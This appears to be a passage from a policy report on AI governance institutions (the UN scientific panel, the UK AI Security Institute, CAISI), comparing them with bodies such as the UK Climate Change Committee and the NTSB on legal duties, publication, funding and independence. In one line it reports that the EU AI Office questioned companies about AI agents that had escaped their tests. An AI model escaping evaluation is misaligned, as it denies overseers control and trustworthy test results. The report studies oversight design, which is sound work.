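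The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre told Politico that he hoped the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 would take it up, because they are more focused than the UN. The Romanian news site DCNews reported both remarks in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. Britain has since proposed its own "Manchester Compact" for the G20.

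In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), on behalf of campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination but said the situation urgently required practical solutions.

The heads of AI companies also addressed the Security Council that month, and Bengio was the only speaker from outside both industry and government. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Guterres had said almost the same thing in July, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. He saw it as a reason to support the panel, but the American government, which had voted against the panel's members, evidently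 drew a different conclusion.

### Too many panels?

The IPS Journal article argues that so many bodies deal with AI that none is responsible when something goes wrong. The scientific documents do overlap. In July 2026 alone, the UN panel's report appeared alongside the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has its own section on assessing loss of control.

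Some of the same people also serve on more than one of these bodies. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU's scientific panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. If the report and the UN panel reach the same conclusion, a government should not treat this as two independent confirmations.

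Bengio and colleagues tried to reduce the duplication by limiting the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. This is a sensible division of labour, and the remaining duplication between panels is a fairly minor problem. The more serious problem is that none of the panels can act, and a fourth summary of the evidence would not solve it.

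The IPS Journal article recommends first deciding what tasks a new body must perform, then giving it the experts and money to perform them. It calls for mandatory registers of risks and an emergency mechanism like the one the United States and China are reportedly working on. It also points out that the Basel Committee, which coordinates bank supervision, works because its members have similar jobs at home, while few countries have an AI ministry and none of those ministries can investigate or punish a company. National bodies may therefore have to come first.

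### Slow reports, cautious words

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. The UN panel cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, an estimate of this length that was accurate at publication would be too low by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 when the next edition appeared.

Both panels have responded with shorter publications. Bengio's team issued two updates in late 2025, between its yearly editions. The UN panel's brief on Hugging Face appeared less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their own accounts of the attack. To publish that quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it could correct later, and did no investigation of its own. This approach works well for explaining an incident that is already public, but it cannot warn governments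 about a model that a company is still keeping private.

The last objection is that requiring experts to agree will make their findings mild. Ressa told reporters that the UN panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Under that rule, the panel could easily leave out or tone down a danger that only a minority of experts take seriously, as is often the case with new dangers.

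The panel's rules offer some protection against watered-down wording. Governments do not approve the text, and no member has to endorse every point, so one dissenter cannot veto a sentence. The panel's language has been fairly strong. Ressa summed up the July report as "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed", and the September press release described the traditional way of safeguarding AI as "unravelling".

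An inspectorate run by governments would face more pressure to soften its findings, because each government would want to protect its own companies. The IPS Journal article suggests copying the OECD's convention against bribery, under which members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so a country can dispute a critical report on itself but cannot block it alone. That rule would let an AI inspectorate publish an assessment of American safeguards even if the US government objected, provided the United States had joined.

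## Which features of a body's design make governments act on its advice?

The feature with the best evidence is a legal duty on the government to respond publicly to its advisers, but it works only for some kinds of advice. The British government has had such a duty to the Climate Change Committee (CCC), an independent panel of experts, since 2008. Parliament has adopted the emissions limits the CCC recommends, but ministers have rejected or sidestepped most of its advice on how to meet them. A basis in law, a legal right to information, freedom to publish, and secure funding with good pay may also help, though the evidence for each is weaker.

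### A duty to reply

A minister who can ignore a report without responding faces no consequences for doing so. If the law requires a written response by a fixed date, officials at least have to read the advice, and opposition politicians can later compare the response with what the government did.

The Climate Change Act 2008 sets up a yearly cycle of reports and replies. One section, *Reports on progress*, requires the Climate Change Committee to tell Parliament whether the country is on course to meet its emissions limits. Another, *Response to Committee's reports on progress*, requires a minister to reply by 15 October to the points raised. The minister can move the deadline by order, and in 2023 it was moved to 31 October. Miliband (2024), in *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 progress report to Parliament*, told a House of Lords committee that the reply to the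 2024 report came on 17 December, five months after a change of government.

A stricter rule applies to carbon budgets, the legal limits on emissions over each five-year period. The CCC recommends a level, and the government must then put a budget into law by a set deadline. A minister who chooses a different level must publish the reasons.

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan's *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (2018) found that Parliament had adopted the recommended headline level for each of the first five budgets. In June 2026, Parliament also adopted the recommended level for the seventh, which requires emissions in 2038–2042 to be 87 per cent below their 1990 level. The government announced the target without detailing how it would meet it, according to the Associated Press's *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut* (2026).

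The committee's detailed policy advice has done much worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, studied the government's replies to 592 recommendations from the CCC's progress reports between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23 per cent of them, nearly always with some qualification. *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), CAST's summary of the same research, reports that ministers rejected 47 per cent of the 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31 per cent. These figures only show what ministers wrote, so some of the accepted advice may never have been carried out.

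This is an unusually good comparison, because the same experts were advising the same governments. It suggests that advice has more effect when the law forces ministers to make a decision than when they only have to write a reply. But some of the advice was also politically harder to follow, since a rule about home heating can lose votes next year, while a target for 2040 requires little from today's minister. If Parliament wanted to copy the stronger mechanism for AI, it could require the government to decide every year, after hearing from AISI, whether to make any safety tests compulsory.

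Dudley and colleagues also found that ministers were nearly five times more likely to accept advice on adapting to climate change if the CCC had made the recommendation before. Repetition may have persuaded them, or advisers may simply repeat proposals they expect ministers to accept eventually. Ministers were less likely to accept advice on cutting emissions if it included a number or a deadline. An adviser could therefore raise its success rate by being vague, but then nobody could check whether the government had kept its word.

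The CCC has had more success supplying material for arguments in Parliament. Averchenkova and colleagues counted 856 mentions of it in parliamentary debates between December 2008 and May 2018. Over most of that period, members cited it almost five times as often as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mentions of the CCC rose from about 7 per 100 mentions of climate change in 2010 to about 13 in 2017.

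The government's opponents used most of this material, and a public report is useful to them even when the minister's reply has no substance. Labour, in opposition for most of the period, made 287 of the 484 mentions in the House of Commons, and the Conservatives made 118. No prime minister mentioned the committee. In the carbon budget debates, about two-thirds of the speakers' references to the CCC that either supported or criticised the government were critical.

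Mentions measure attention rather than influence, and the committee's own chairman, Lord Deben, made 5.8 per cent of them as a member of the House of Lords. Fankhauser is himself a former member of the CCC. Still, *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), a later peer-reviewed paper by the same researchers, found little evidence that the government used the committee to justify decisions it had already made. A follow-up by Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, draws on more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions from 2019 to 2025, so members have evidently not lost interest.

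### When ministers said no

Ministers have rejected or neglected some of the CCC's advice. In 2011 they set the fourth carbon budget at the level it recommended but left two earlier budgets looser than it wanted. Averchenkova and colleagues report that the government later hoped, against the committee's advice, to use the slack to make up for exceeding future limits. In 2016 Parliament adopted the fifth budget but left out international shipping. For years ministers also did little about the committee's repeated warnings that homes would overheat.

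Governments can get around the duty to reply by announcing a decision before asking for advice, as the dispute over Heathrow Airport shows. BBC News' *Ministers yet to seek climate advice on Heathrow expansion* reported that the government backed a larger Heathrow without first consulting the CCC. The transport secretary later asked for the committee's views in the UK government's *Letter to the Climate Change Committee*, but ministers had already publicly committed themselves. On current trends, aviation emissions in 2050 would be roughly double what the committee recommends, according to Carbon Brief's *UK aviation emissions to be 50% higher than thought by 2050*.

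The CCC cannot punish any of this. Averchenkova and colleagues say it relies on political embarrassment and on the threat that campaigners will take the government to court. The High Court ruled against the government's climate plans in 2022 and 2024. Campaigners could win these cases because the carbon budgets are law. A duty to reply to AISI, with no legal target behind it, would give them much less to sue over.

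The Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils* (2021) also concludes that a legal obligation to respond strongly influences how much effect a climate council's advice has. The duty requires little beyond officials' time. Its main weakness is that officials learn to meet the deadline without committing to anything, by promising to "explore" or "consult on" a proposal.

### A statute for AISI?

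A statutory footing should let advisers give unwelcome advice without fearing that a minister will quickly abolish their organisation. The CCC, set up by the Climate Change Act, has kept working under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments. The Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act, but they would first have to win an election and pass a bill. By contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed its AI board with a single memo.

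A statute does not guarantee funding. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but left its founding law in place. A statute can also commit a body to outdated duties. If Parliament had set AISI's duties in law in 2023, it might have limited the institute to testing models shortly before release. AISI has since concluded that some risks emerge earlier, during development. A good statute would protect the institute's existence and independence but let its staff decide what to test.

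Few members of the public have campaigned for a statutory body. In May 2026 the UK Parliament petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* had nine of the 10,000 signatures it needed to get a government response. The petitioners wanted the institute to have legal authority to evaluate models before release and block dangerous ones. They argued that this would also protect its impartiality and help it last.

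ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes further. A company would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The largest data centres would also need a licence, as would developers who build applications on a licensed model. A security board could order a model to be shut down. AISI would need far more lawyers and inspectors to do this, and the scientists who joined it to do research might not want to stay.

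The government once agreed with the milder idea. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, it told a House of Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its role. ControlAI treats a similar promise as support for its own, much more ambitious plan.

Ministers later emphasised existing regulators and AISI's research. Asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October, when asked about binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd stressed AISI's scientific research. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Existing regulators can use AISI's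 help, and a witness told a UK Parliament committee that AISI often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. But most regulators deal with AI only once somebody is using it, which is too late for a model that becomes dangerous inside a laboratory.

### Would a right to information scare companies off?

With a legal right to information, testers would not have to stay on good terms with the companies to get it. Critics usually object that companies cooperate with AISI because it is not a regulator, and that if it became one, it would be dealing with their lawyers instead of their engineers.

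A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of very few organisations that had been able to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No law required Anthropic to give AISI this access, or required OpenAI and Anthropic to give AISI's testers an early look at safeguards.

But by September Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. AISI was not a regulator in June or in September, so its status cannot explain why it lost access. American policy might explain it, since the US government had applied export controls to the two earlier models. If so, a British statute would not have secured access either, because Parliament cannot compel a company to break American law.

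Experience in other industries suggests that companies will cooperate with a body that can also compel them to hand over evidence. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or order anyone to change anything. Manufacturers still lend it their engineers, partly because nobody can use the board's conclusions against them in a lawsuit for damages. A similar arrangement would give AISI a right to see models and incident records, with a promise that AISI itself would not punish companies for what it finds.

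The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft maker wants to know why its plane crashed, whereas an AI company may not want outsiders to examine a model that has not yet hurt anyone. AISI would also need secure premises if the right covered a model's weights. Nobody has yet given an AI institute a right of this kind without also making it a regulator, so we can only guess how the right would affect cooperation. The EU AI Office, which is a regulator, got replies to its questions about AI agents that had escaped their tests. Replies to formal questions are less useful than an early look at a safeguard, but getting them doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

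### Freedom to publish

If only a minister sees a body's advice, it can't persuade anyone else. The CCC sends its reports to Parliament, so the government cannot keep them private. AISI publishes a good deal, but Burnham's office released AISI's letter of November 2026, and another prime minister might have withheld it. Publication can also stop quickly, as it did at CAISI.

A statute can protect an advisory body without protecting its chairman, as the British government's dispute with its drugs advisers showed. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has been a statutory body since 1971. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed its chairman, David Nutt, who had argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs, including cannabis. Some other members resigned in protest. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would have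 protected Nutt better.

Publishing has drawbacks for an AI institute. A detailed report on how to get round a safeguard would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Companies may also share less if they expect the institute to publish it, and ministers may stop asking awkward questions if every answer becomes public. One solution is to publish the main findings by default, a fixed number of days after the developer receives them, and let officials remove only the details that would help an attacker.

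### Money and pay

Advisers who depend on the government for money every year have a reason to avoid criticising it harshly. The CCC's spending fell from £4.36 million in 2010/11 to £3.47 million in 2016/17, a cut of a fifth before adjusting for inflation, and its staff shrank from 34 to 28. Averchenkova and colleagues call its financial dependence on the government it scrutinises a "clear shortcoming", but they found no evidence that the dependence had done harm. The committee became more critical as its budget shrank.

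A budget fixed for five years would give AISI more protection than a yearly one. Another option is to charge the companies. ControlAI suggests that fees could fund an American regulator, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fees would make testers less dependent on politicians but more dependent on the industry, particularly if the companies helped set the amount. The FDA negotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years. Parliament could avoid such negotiations by setting a levy itself.

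Pay matters more for AI than for climate policy, because the few people who can test a frontier model can also help build one. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but modest compared with pay at a leading laboratory. Higher salaries would cause resentment elsewhere in government, but low salaries would leave AISI with people the companies didn't want or who plan to leave for a company soon.

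### Close to ministers, or independent of them?

A body close to ministers gets heard sooner, but ministers can more easily silence it, rename it or give it different work. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office and CAISI's informal reports to the White House show both the advantage and the risk.

The CCC has tried to be both close to government and independent of it. Its staff talk to officials constantly, but its reports go to Parliament. Even so, the Heathrow dispute led people to question its independence. Barry Gardiner, a Labour MP, told BBC News he was seriously worried that it was "acquiescing" in the government's plans for aviation. *The shameful failure to address climate change*, published by LADACAN, a group that campaigns against aircraft noise, points out that the committee used to oppose any net expansion of airports until there was a national plan to control their emissions. That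 recommendation was missing from its February 2025 advice, published weeks after the chancellor backed Heathrow's expansion.

The timing proves very little, because the committee must have written most of that advice before the chancellor spoke. The committee also still speaks out. In September 2026 the Climate Change Committee said that the government could not expand Heathrow without requiring the aviation industry to clean up its emissions. But advisers who talk to ministers every week will find it hard to prove that they changed their minds for scientific reasons.

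ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* concludes from several studies that advisers who are independent of short-term electoral politics are more likely to influence policy. But independence is not enough by itself. The paper also cites research suggesting that Denmark's climate council had little influence, because Danish parties settle climate policy in agreements among themselves.

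Politicians can also change an expert committee's advice by changing its members. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but still allowed scientists employed by the industries it regulates. A federal judge struck the rule down in 2020. Staggered terms and published criteria for appointments make it harder for politicians to reshape a committee.

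Capture by industry is often less visible. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, studied how nearly 1,400 FDA advisory committee members voted between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. For AI, this suggests that an expert who advises only one laboratory is a bigger problem than one who has worked with several.

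People already move between the companies and the institutes. Jade Leung came to AISI from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, who first led the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Recruits from the companies bring knowledge that a government could hardly get any other way. No study seems to have examined whether such moves affect what the institutes find.

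Studies of other agencies conflict on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a reputation for skill helped them get the job. A long ban on joining an AI company would probably drive away the specialists AISI most needs. Keeping testers off the models of any company they have recently left or are talking to about a job would deter fewer of them.

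### Six bodies compared

The table rates six bodies on the five features. "Partly" covers a wide range, and another reader could reasonably change several of the ratings.

Six cases cannot show which feature matters most, because the features tend to occur together and the bodies work on different subjects in different political systems. Rost, who rated six ways of governing AI on six criteria, similarly warns that so few cases can suggest patterns but not establish causes.

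The two bodies that governments have the strongest duty to answer have had very different results. The transportation secretary must answer the American safety board within 90 days, and by the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations. British ministers accepted less than a quarter of the CCC's. Unlike the CCC, the safety board can issue subpoenas, but that may not explain the gap, because the board also recommends narrow repairs after people have died, and its count includes advice that recipients took years to adopt. AISI has almost none of the five features, yet it got companies to repair their safeguards and a prime minister to repeat its warning.

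| Body | Statutory footing | Duty on government to reply | Legal right to information | Freedom to publish | Secure money and good pay | What followed its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee (UK) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: ministers set the budget | Parliament adopted its targets; ministers accepted 23% of its other advice |
| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | Yes | Yes, within 90 days | Yes | Yes | Partly: Congress votes the money each year | Adoption of about four-fifths, by its own count |
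| EU scientific panel on AI | Yes | Partly: the AI Office must decide on a qualified alert but need not explain closing it | Partly: through the AI Office | Partly: the Commission can withhold business secrets | Partly: pay only for tasks the AI Office requests | Questions to two companies |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US, closed 1995) | Yes | No | Partly: from federal agencies | Partly: its board authorised release | No | Some influence on laws |
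| AISI (UK) | No | No | No | Partly: ministers could stop it | Partly: a large budget without legal protection | Repairs to safeguards; public warnings by the prime minister |
| CAISI (US) | No | No | No | No: it has stopped publishing | No | Repairs to safeguards; little visible effect on policy |
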